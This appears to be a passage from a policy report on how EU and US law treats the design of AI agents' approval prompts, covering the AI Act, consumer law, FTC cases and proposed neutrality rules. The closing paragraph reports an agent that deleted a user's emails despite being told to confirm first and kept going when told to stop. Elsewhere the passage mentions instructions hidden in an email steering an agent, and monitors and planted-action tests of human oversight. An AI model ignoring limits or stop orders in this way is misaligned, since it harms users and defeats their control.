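None of this is law yet. Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed on its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027, according to Rudl. Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, and the political groups still disagreed widely in early October 2026, according to Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Parliament could still try to restore the browser signal. Under the Council's text, member states would have 24 months after the law enters into force to change their national rules, so websites in some countries might not have to comply until 2029 or later.

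## Which existing and proposed laws reach agents' approval prompts?

A company can steer people towards approval by making "Allow" bright blue on a prompt, selecting it in advance, and moving "Refuse" behind a button labelled "More options". Which laws apply depends on what the agent is doing and who is asked to approve it. Consumer law protects a consumer whose shopping agent uses such a prompt to ask whether to buy headphones. The EU's AI Act will cover the prompt if a hiring agent uses it to ask a recruiter whether to send rejections to 40 applicants. Hardly any law deals with the prompt if a coding agent uses it to ask a company's programmer whether to delete a branch.

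### The AI Act and the hiring agent

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems for high-risk uses. These include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, but not ordinary shopping or coding. The approval prompt does not affect this classification. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a system does not become high-risk because its design encourages people to over-rely on it.

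Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The provider must enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must follow the provider's instructions.

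Neither article mentions colours, defaults or the order of buttons. The duty on automation bias doesn't fit styling well, because a recruiter may press the blue button just to clear a queue, without trusting the AI. The general requirement of effective oversight fits better, since hiding "Refuse" makes the system harder to override.

A firm that builds its own hiring agent and uses it under its own name is the provider, so Article 14 applies to it directly. A firm that buys a finished agent and restyles the prompt starts out as a deployer, but the Act treats a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider. A change can be substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance with requirements such as Article 14. Hiding the "Refuse" option could arguably be enough to give a deployer all the provider's duties.

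No court has tested that argument, because these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A hiring agent launched in early 2027 could therefore keep a bad approval prompt, and it is unclear whether restyling the prompt later would end the exemption.

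### Why the duty is hard to enforce

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. It places the duty on the provider, who controls the interface, but psychologists also trace automation bias to workload, training and other conditions that the deployer controls. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty to the extent that they control the causes.

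They also fear that providers will treat the duty as a notice requirement and only tell overseers that people tend to trust AI too much. Such a notice may not help, since the new warning text in Chrome's redesign changed behaviour very little on its own. Laux and Ruschemeier reply that the article requires effective oversight, so a measure should count only if it works.

An authority would then have to prove that it had not worked. Awareness is a state of mind, so the authority would probably look for over-reliance instead, and one bad decision rarely proves that. A recruiter who wrongly rejected someone may have deferred to the system or made their own mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier say that re-creating the recruiter's working conditions in an experiment would probably cost too much. They expect authorities to rely on expert witnesses, who could check the time stamps for decisions made too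 quickly.

Often nobody knows what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and colleagues, in which a provider treats a hiring system as fair if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the test, but picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. A recruiter who approves the list may have over-relied on the system, or may have reasonably decided that a difference of one person means little.

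Testing the old and new prompts with planted actions, such as a proposal to reject an applicant who plainly meets every requirement, would avoid some of these problems. The cost of the test also seems less of an obstacle for a large employer, because breaching these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, the test would measure the prompt's average effect and wouldn't explain why a particular recruiter rejected a particular applicant.

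Laux and Ruschemeier also see a risk that overseers will reject too much. Because Article 14 mentions only over-reliance, a provider might encourage such rejections out of caution. The harm would fall on the deployer and the applicants.

Job applicants in the EU can also already rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that a company makes solely by automated means. Data protection authorities do not accept token human involvement as enough to avoid this restriction. If a recruiter approves whatever the agent proposes, a rejected applicant can argue that the software made the decision. The employer's approval records would then be more important evidence than the appearance of the prompt's buttons.

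### The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act could apply to all three prompts. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

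Few restyled prompts would meet all these conditions. Judging by the banner experiments, hiding "Refuse" could change many people's answers, but a brighter "Allow" probably would not. Buying unwanted headphones is also not a significant harm. The hiring prompt is a stronger case because the ban covers harm to people other than the person manipulated, such as the rejected applicants. A company could still argue that its designers used a standard button template and did not intend to manipulate anyone, or that ordinary software generated the prompt without the AI's involvement.

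### Platforms and online shops

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, seems at first to describe the restyled prompt. It forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It also lets the European Commission issue guidelines on specific practices, including giving one choice more prominence than the others.

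But Article 25 applies only to online platforms, services such as marketplaces and social networks that publish what their users supply. It also excludes practices already covered by the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law on how businesses treat consumers (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). An independent shopping agent is normally not a platform. A marketplace's own shopping assistant may be part of one, but its prompts to consumers would usually fall under the directive and so outside Article 25. The article might still apply to prompts for business users, for example if a site that publishes their code also runs a coding agent for them.

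The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that change what consumers buy, but has no specific rule on buttons. The Consumer Rights Directive requires an order button to make clear that pressing it creates an obligation to pay, and it bars sellers from charging for extras that the buyer accepted only by leaving a box ticked.

These rules are written for a consumer who presses the seller's button. With a shopping agent, the consumer presses "Allow" in the agent's window and the agent presses the seller's button, so the consumer may never see the wording that the law requires. It is unsettled whether "Allow" must then carry the same wording.

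### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It covers only dealings between businesses and consumers, so it would not help the programmer or the recruiter.

Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces from platforms to every trader with an online interface. It would also prohibit designs likely to "materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers" in other ways. An annex would list designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to the list without a new law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that Euronews counted ten banned practices, including pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups. A shopping agent could fall under these two bans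 if it preselected an extended warranty or kept urging its user to turn off confirmations.

A button that is just brighter would be harder to challenge. At the launch, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, gave the example of a shop that falsely claims to have only five items left (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*). Such a lie is easier to prove than a colour's small influence. An authority would probably need an experiment on the specific prompt to show that colour alone distorts what people buy.

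Article 26 would apply directly to AI agents. It covers businesses that offer consumers an "automated system", meaning software that can take actions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding contracts, without human intervention. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, the agent would have to let consumers choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria they set, such as a price above a chosen limit, or none. They could change their choice at any time. Financial services would be exempt.

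The proposal therefore requires the agent to ask the consumer when to seek approval, but does not require approval before every purchase. If the consumer wants to confirm purchases, the agent must also show key information about the contract before they commit. Neither published summary of Article 26 mentions the size, colour or order of the prompt's answer options.

Other articles would restrict the form of the prompt indirectly. Article 10 would apply to it as to any other consumer interface. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) also lists an Article 29, which would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the new digital rules. A prompt that hides "Refuse" arguably undermines the consumer's choice to confirm purchases. In the headphones example, this looks like the strongest argument against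 the restyled prompt under any of the EU laws considered here.

The question on first use may matter more than any later prompt, because one answer could apply to hundreds of purchases. Participants in Ting Yan's study mostly chose "ask" when they wrote rules for an assistant, so many consumers may prefer to keep confirming purchases. A company that wants fewer interruptions could make the no-confirmation option more prominent. Because the consumer must choose "expressly", a preselected answer should be hard to defend, but whether a brighter one is allowed would again depend on Article 10.

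If an agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer had chosen not to be asked. For example, an agent allowed to make 20 small purchases a month without asking would still have to ask each time if it earned a commission on them, but not if it was paid by subscription. This protects consumers where the agent is least trustworthy, but the company designing those prompts would earn more when people say yes, as many websites do with consent banners.

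Prompts that don't concern a contract would fall outside Article 26. If an agent asks to read its user's private messages, for example, only the general ban in Article 10 and data protection law would apply.

The legal scholar Christoph Busch welcomes the proposal in Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues' *Digitalregeln* (2026) on the grounds that neither the Digital Services Act nor the AI Act regulates AI buying agents. Neither law has rules specific to these agents, but the AI Act's ban on manipulation can still apply. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal adequately protects people who use agents.

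The proposal is at the start of the legislative process, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council has taken a position. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, and Busch and colleagues' publisher cites a timetable under which it would be fully binding by 2030. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in certain cross-border cases. Until the new rules apply, the existing directives govern shopping agents.

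### Buttons and unwanted charges in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of Article 10, but a 1914 law lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has used this power, and a law on online subscriptions, against companies whose buttons led people to pay for things they did not want.

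The FTC's case against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, is the closest to a complaint about styling. The FTC alleged that a confusing and inconsistent button layout let players buy items with a single press, for example while waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview an item. Epic agreed in 2022 to pay $245 million in refunds, and the order forbids it from charging people through dark patterns or without their affirmative consent. An approval prompt has a similar fault if pressing Enter by accident approves a purchase.

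In an earlier case against Apple, a password prompt worked much like a "don't ask again" option. When a parent typed a password to approve one purchase in a child's game, Apple also allowed unlimited further purchases for 15 minutes without telling the parent. Apple agreed in 2014 to refund at least $32.5 million. Google settled a similar case that year over a 30-minute window, and in 2016 a federal court found Amazon liable for billing parents for children's purchases without their informed consent. A shopping agent that treats one "Allow" as permission for the whole session would invite the same complaint if the prompt didn't disclose this.

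In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The settlement requires a clear and conspicuous button for declining Prime, which Amazon may no longer label "No, I don't want Free Shipping". These terms come closer to requiring neutral design than those in the other cases, but they don't require the accept and decline buttons to match. Settlements bind only the companies that sign them, so they show what the FTC objects to but don't create a general rule.

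All these cases involved money, and most of the people affected were consumers. The FTC sometimes treats small businesses as consumers, so it might act against a provider whose coding agent tricked them into paying for upgrades. It would have much less reason to pursue a large company over prompts shown to its own programmers.

### American laws on agents and automated hiring

Newer American laws and proposals deal more with who is responsible for an agent's actions than with how the agent asks for permission. In a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over the shopping agent Comet, a federal appeals court held in August 2026 that, under the federal computer fraud law, the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems. According to Legal 500, the Commission's proposal rests on the same premise, treating the agent as acting for the consumer. The court's decision concerned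 access, so it does not settle who pays when a badly designed prompt leads to an unwanted purchase.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that another person was at fault, and a record showing that a user pressed "Allow" would support that argument. The injured party could answer with evidence that the prompt's design made refusal unlikely, so the design could matter in court even though AB 316 does not mention it.

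California's privacy regulations will affect the hiring agent from January 2027. They require a company, among other duties, to notify applicants when it uses software to replace or substantially replace a human hiring decision. The company avoids these duties only if a person knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who accepts every proposal without reading it does not meet that test. The regulations therefore set a standard for the review but again leave the design of the prompt to the company.

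In Congress, Senator Mark Warner's bill S. 5051 would let people appoint registered agents to act for them on large platforms. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says that these agents would have duties of loyalty covering data use, privacy and cybersecurity, and that the FTC would run the register. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* compares the bill's requirement that platforms work with independent agents to the EU's Digital Markets Act. The bill's main provisions do not regulate approval prompts directly, though a duty of loyalty might restrict prompts that serve the provider at the user's expense.

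### What remains for the coding agent

Few laws specifically address the approval prompts shown to programmers, because lawmakers usually expect companies to protect themselves through contracts. If an approved command leaks customers' personal data, the GDPR's security rules still apply to the company, whatever the prompt looked like.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may come closest to regulating the prompt itself. From 11 December 2027, it will require software sold in the EU to be secure by default. An authority could object to a downloadable coding agent that preselects approval for destructive commands, although the Act does not mention such prompts. The Act applies to the manufacturer, so a company that restyles a prompt only for its own staff would probably not be covered.

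New EU product liability rules will let people claim compensation when defective software destroys their data, unless the data is used for professional purposes. The rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone whose agent deletes the family photos may have a claim under these rules, but a company that loses its customer database in the same way will not.

The table shows which laws could apply to the restyled prompt in each setting.

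| Law | Shopping agent | Company's coding agent | Hiring agent | Relevant requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 for hiring) | No | No | Yes | Effective oversight, with no button rules |
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Only with significant harm | Only with significant harm | Only with significant harm | No purposeful manipulation |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Rarely | No | Yes, if human review is a formality | Real human involvement |
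| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Rarely | Only on a platform | Only on a platform | No manipulative interfaces |
| Current EU consumer law | Yes | No | No | Clear payment button, no pre-ticked extras |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Yes | No | No | Choice of when to confirm, no manipulative interfaces |
| Cyber Resilience Act (from December 2027) | If sold as software | If sold as software | If sold as software | Secure default settings |
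| US law enforced by the FTC | Yes | Possibly, for small businesses | Unlikely | Informed consent to charges |
| California rules on automated decisions (from January 2027) | No | No | Yes, without real human review | Reviewer must analyse the output |

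## Should the law require approval prompts to be neutral?

Existing laws on agents don't clearly require "Allow" and "Refuse" to look alike. A legislature could add a neutrality rule requiring every answer to be equally prominent and equally easy to choose, with none preselected. The evidence supports some parts of such a rule much better than others. Banning prompts that hide the refusal or preselect approval would do little harm in almost any case, but strictly requiring equal buttons would also outlaw designs that protect people.

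### The case for a rule

Companies that deploy agents usually gain when people approve the agents' actions. Each approval moves a task towards completion, and a shopping agent may also earn a commission. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) notes that an agent run by a merchant may have an incentive to steer people towards the merchant's own products. A firm has less incentive to encourage approval when it designs a prompt for its own programmers, because it also bears the loss if they delete a database by mistake.

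An approval can also harm people who never see the prompt. A recruiter who dislikes a hiring agent's prompt can complain to the employer, but a rejected applicant doesn't know how the prompt was designed. A contract between the employer and the agent's provider is unlikely to protect the applicant either. Harm to people like the applicant is a better reason for a public rule than harm to users, who can change their settings or choose another product.

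Equal buttons are also easy to check. An authority enforcing a neutrality rule would mostly need to look at the prompt, whereas under a general ban on manipulation it may have to prove that a particular design distorts people's decisions. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, makes a similar argument for the blacklist of designs in the proposed Digital Fairness Act. Domínguez de Olazábal writes that existing consumer law often prohibits deceptive designs already, but that they have kept spreading because regulators must establish unfairness through complex legal assessments.

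The last argument for a neutrality rule is that it would make it harder for a company to steer a person's answer and then cite that answer in its defence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent platforms on which an agent may resume only after an "explicit, recorded decision" by a person. The record shows who clicked "Allow", but it may not show that "Refuse" was on a second screen. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, points out that a human operator can remain responsible for a decision even though the system has shaped their attention and confidence. A narrower remedy would be to make the company store an image of the prompt with each recorded approval.

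### The case against

Nobody has published an experiment on whether the colour of an agent's approval prompt changes what people approve. On consent banners, colour had a small effect at most, while hiding the option to refuse had a large one. The lack of evidence is therefore a much stronger argument against regulating colour than against regulating hidden refusal options.

Supporters of a neutrality rule could reply that waiting for evidence is risky. Busch argues that for shopping agents in general, acting too late is now a greater risk than acting too early, because the EU regulated online platforms only after a few companies had come to dominate. But this argument applies less to button design. A company can restyle a prompt in an afternoon, so lawmakers could add a rule on colour later without having to restructure an industry.

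Another objection is that equal buttons don't make anyone read. Even with the most informative interface that Hossain and colleagues tested, people missed some dangers that depended on earlier steps, and equal buttons would have given them no information about those steps. A neutrality rule can still be worth having if it removes one of several causes of error. The greater danger is that companies, and perhaps courts, would treat a neutral prompt as proof that someone had reviewed the action properly. A legislature could prevent this by stating that a compliant prompt doesn't by itself show effective oversight.

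The most serious objection is that strict neutrality would forbid protective design. Chrome's redesigned security warning, which made far more people turn back, had a bright button for the safe answer and hid the unsafe one. Asking someone to type a folder's name before deleting it would also break a rule that both answers take equal effort. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that approval prompts show a green signal for actions that are easy to undo, yellow for those that are hard to undo, and red for irreversible ones. A neutrality rule would allow this signal if it covered only the buttons, but might not if it covered the whole prompt.

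### Preferences and safety

Neutral design makes sense for consent banners because the right answer depends on what the visitor wants, and only the visitor can say what that is. A design that pushes visitors towards one answer replaces their preference with the designer's.

An approval prompt often asks whether an action is safe, or whether it stays within what the user requested. Such a question can have a right answer before anyone clicks, and the two possible mistakes rarely cost the same. Let p be the chance that an action is unsafe, U the cost of approving an unsafe action, and R the cost of refusing an acceptable one. Approving then has an expected cost of p × U, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R. A reviewer who wants to keep costs down should refuse when

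p > R / (R + U)

If approving an unsafe action is 99 times as bad as refusing an acceptable one, the reviewer should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the reviewer should refuse only when it is above 50%. Making the approve and refuse buttons equally prominent leaves habit and time pressure to determine the reviewer's threshold, and doesn't move it to either level.

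The same reasoning shows when a protective design saves time overall. In the invented example from the discussion of security warnings, such a design made people refuse 49 more acceptable actions for each additional unsafe one they stopped. If each needless refusal wastes two minutes of a programmer's time, the design saves time when the average unsafe action would take more than 98 minutes to repair. That is probably true of requests to change a live database but not of requests to run tests. A law can hardly set the right threshold for every action, but it can leave designers free to favour refusal where mistakes would take a long time to repair.

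Purchases are hard to place on either side of the distinction. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan counted a $25 airport lounge pass as overreach because the user's task did not call for one. Of the 34 people who reviewed every action, 11 approved the pass, and some of them may have wanted it. Yan therefore judges actions by two standards, whether the task authorised them and whether the person wanted the assistant to take them. Conversely, the task required a ride to the airport, but a participant might still have wanted the assistant to ask before spending money on it.

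Personal data raises a similar problem. Whether an assistant may read someone's bank transactions seems to be a matter of preference (12 of the same 34 people allowed it) unless instructions hidden in an email caused the agent to ask. In that case the request is a security threat, though the prompt may look exactly the same. Private messages also contain other people's words, so the user's preference can't fully settle whether the agent should read them.

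If the law had one rule for prompts about preferences and another for prompts about safety, someone would have to decide which rule applies to each prompt. In practice, that would often be the company that profits from approvals. A ban on designs that favour approval would avoid the need for this decision, because steering users towards "Allow" is hard to justify for either kind of prompt.

But refusing isn't always safer. An agent may ask to install an urgent security update, or to stop a program that is filling up a disk. A hiring agent may ask to invite an applicant the recruiter would otherwise overlook. A ban on favouring approval would still let the designer give such requests two equal buttons and explain what will happen if the person refuses. Some people would refuse by mistake, but fewer than with a design that favours refusal.

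### Five possible rules

The table compares neutrality with four alternatives. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence about banners, warnings and agents' prompts.

| Rule | Evidence | Cost | Enforcement | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal prominence and effort, nothing preselected | Good for effort and preselection on banners, weak for colour | Low | Simple once an authority can see the prompt | Forbids protective design |
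| Ban only on favouring approval | The same | Low | The same | Companies may make approving too tedious |
| Standard dialog that deployers can't restyle | Untested for agents | High to develop, low to adopt | Simple | More habituation, poor fit for some tasks |
| Planted-action test with published results | Measures unsafe approvals directly | High for each test | Needs independent test cases | Companies may drop prompts altogether |
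| Fewer prompts, with limits enforced by software | Promising in small tests | High | Feasible for specific limits | People don't see the software's mistakes |

Equal prominence would be harder to enforce for agents than for websites. Anyone can visit a website and take a screenshot of its banner, but an approval prompt appears in the middle of a task, often in software that only a company's staff can open. Even for public websites, Grossman and colleagues had a person sort the screenshots by banner type, although software measured the buttons' prominence. A text menu also has to list one answer first. Shuffling the order each time would be neutral on average, but people who answer by habit would then approve some actions by accident.

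Companies may also respond to a strict rule by using designs it doesn't cover. Grossman and colleagues found that EU websites were about 48% more likely than other websites to make "accept" the most eye-catching button. They see this as a response to stricter privacy law, although the sites may differ in other ways. They also found that 13.9% of EU websites showed a different banner to visitors from the United States. A company could likewise show neutral approval prompts only in countries that require them.

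The second option, banning only designs that favour approval, has a precedent in California, where companies may make the more private answer easier or more prominent, but not the less private one. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban some of these designs. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that its blacklist includes making consumers think the highlighted choice is their only one. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the list also covers deliberately complicated ways of refusing. Sibony and colleagues describe a separate ban on circumvention, which might cover variations that are not on the list. These rules protect only consumers, so recruiters and programmers would need a separate rule.

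The evidence suggests that a law requiring neutral approval prompts should first prohibit companies from hiding the option to refuse or preselecting approval. It should also stop them from making "always allow" more prominent than "allow once", because "always allow" approves later requests too. A ban on brighter "Allow" buttons would cost companies almost nothing, but it would probably prevent few unsafe approvals. The main risk of such a law is that a company worried about blame makes approving so tedious that people turn the prompts off, as many Claude Code users already do.

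With a standard dialog, deployers would not design their own approval prompts. Phones already work this way. The operating system draws the box in which an app asks to use the camera, and the app can add little more than a reason. A standard dialog could also let every deployer rely on a single good test. Detecting an effect as small as the one estimated for highlighting takes about 3,000 people, and paying them at the rates Elangovan and colleagues paid would cost $75,000 to $300,000. An industry could afford that, though few small deployers could.

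The difficulty is that agents ask for very different things. Wang and colleagues surveyed agent systems and found some prompts with only "allow" and "deny", such as those in ChatGPT Actions. They also found that the coding tool Cursor lets administrators choose whether to allow an action, warn about it, require an extra check or deny it. Claude Code shows file edits as a comparison of the old and new versions, while the research system IsolateGPT bundles related actions into one decision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a third button, "Modify", which lets the person edit the action before approving it.

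A standard could allow for this variety by fixing only part of the dialog and letting the product choose how to display a file or a purchase. Based on Hossain and colleagues' design, the fixed part might contain the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, and its combined effect with earlier steps, each linked to the evidence behind it. Research on repeated warnings suggests that people might pay less attention to all prompts if they looked the same, so a standard would need a distinct version for rare and dangerous actions.

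The law could require companies to plant harmful requests and measure how often people catch them, instead of regulating the design of the buttons. Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers shows that a large provider can do this. A legislature would have to decide who writes the planted requests, because a company could choose obvious ones and publish an excellent score. An independent body could keep a secret collection of realistic cases and replace them regularly. Companies should also have to publish how often people approve harmless requests.

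Publishing a bad result might not lead to a better prompt. Anthropic presented its testers' poor result as a reason to let software review most actions instead, as its own staff had already begun to do. Willison quotes Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work on Claude Code, as saying that "almost every single person" at Anthropic uses auto mode. If the software does catch more dangerous actions, dropping the prompts may be the right response. But a law that covered only prompts would let a company escape testing by removing them, so the same test should apply to whatever reviews actions in the person's place.

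The fifth option is to ask people less often and let software enforce the limits. Deny and allow rules like those in Claude Code settle the clear cases, and only the rest reach a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) bases such rules on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft argued in a submission to the US government that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should reach human reviewers.

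Hossain and colleagues' monitor gives some idea of what such limits could achieve. It tracks where each file came from without relying on the agent's account, and it distinguishes violations from cases where evidence is missing. In the test runs described earlier, blocking both prevented most of the unsafe actions. This is a much larger reduction than anyone has shown for a change in styling, although it comes from simulated tasks.

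Yan's results are less encouraging for rules that cover whole categories of action. In a separate test, a model sorted tools into categories so that software could apply rules such as "never delete anything". This method failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to a person reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan concludes that the sorting is not reliable enough to be the only safeguard. People who wrote rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they did not reliably spend less time overall when the time spent writing the rules was included.

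An authority could verify a specific limit, such as a spending cap, by asking the agent to exceed it. A vague duty to set "appropriate" limits would be much harder to enforce. The company would also write many of the allow rules, and it might let through purchases that earn it a commission. The Digital Fairness Act addresses that problem well by requiring agents with a conflict of interest to always ask the consumer.

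### Lessons from payments and cockpits

Lawmakers have standardised displays before, and the closest precedent for a shopping agent is in online payment. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, an order button must read "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If it doesn't, the order doesn't bind the consumer. The shop can still choose the button's colour. A similar penalty would suit approval prompts, because a company that hid "Refuse" could lose the right to rely on the approval in court. That would make it harder for the company to blame the user, but it wouldn't reverse what the agent had done, such as deleting a file.

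The wording rule doesn't work when an agent buys through a direct connection to the shop's software, because nobody presses the shop's button. Busch says complying with such screen-based rules is "structurally impossible" in that setting and suggests building consent into the protocols that agents and shops use to communicate. For agents, a standard for the data behind the prompt may therefore matter more than a standard for how the prompt looks.

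EU rules on authenticating online payments offer a model for tying an approval to a specific action. The bank must show the customer the amount and the recipient, and changing either one cancels the approval. Hossain and colleagues' system likewise ties an approval to the exact action that the person reviewed and checks again if the details change. The payment rules work very well as a model for this requirement, but less well for deciding what a prompt must display. An amount and a recipient describe a payment almost completely, but no two fields describe what a shell command will do.

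Cockpit alerts are a precedent for deliberately non-neutral design. European and American certification rules for large aircraft assign red to warnings that need an immediate response and amber or yellow to cautions, and they limit other uses of those colours. The colours work partly because pilots train with them and designers must limit the effects of false and nuisance alerts. A programmer who sees a hundred approval prompts a day has neither that training nor that protection from false alerts. In the Chrome experiment, people heeded a yellow warning less often than a grey one. The lesson for agents is to reserve one distinctive signal for irreversible actions and use it rarely.

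Some laws require a particular control without standardising the whole display. ECC-Net, the EU's network of consumer advice centres, notes that Germany and France require a clear and easily accessible "cancel button" on websites that sell subscriptions. This is a good precedent for requiring "Refuse" on the first screen, but not for requiring the button to match "Allow". The Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would also require games to disable virtual currencies by default for minors until a parent approves, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. This default is protective, so the Commission is not treating neutrality as a goal in itself.

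### Who does the work?

A more fundamental objection is that design rules leave the burden on users. Domínguez de Olazábal raises it about addictive features such as autoplay, for which the Digital Fairness Act would mostly require an off switch. The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting companies' business models. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of what happened with cookies, when companies made consent choices difficult to get through and people's frustration became an argument for weakening privacy law.

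Requiring neutral approval prompts might not help people who receive too many of them. Someone who must answer a hundred prompts a day has a hundred decisions to make, however the buttons look. The best reply is that banning prompts that hide the option to refuse would at least reduce the work, because people would no longer have to search for "No". This is a good reason for the ban, but the ban wouldn't reduce the number of prompts.

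Answering that complaint means giving companies a duty they can't pass on to users. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposes that consumer law should require "fairness by design and by default" as part of a business's professional diligence. For agents, this could mean that the company must block actions it knows the user has forbidden and set safe limits before the first task. Leaving users to write the limits would not be enough, because they may mostly choose "ask", as people did in Yan's study, and then have to make the decisions themselves.

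Such duties could be too burdensome for a small firm whose agent only asks its own staff about test runs. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from a Brussels think tank on regulation, argues that rules should address problems only where they arise and should not overburden other traders. Lawmakers could follow that principle by requiring tests and software limits only for large providers and for agents that can seriously harm outsiders. The ban on hidden refusals and preselected approvals could still apply to everyone, since complying costs little.

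No rule about approval prompts can help when an agent acts without requesting approval. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to.
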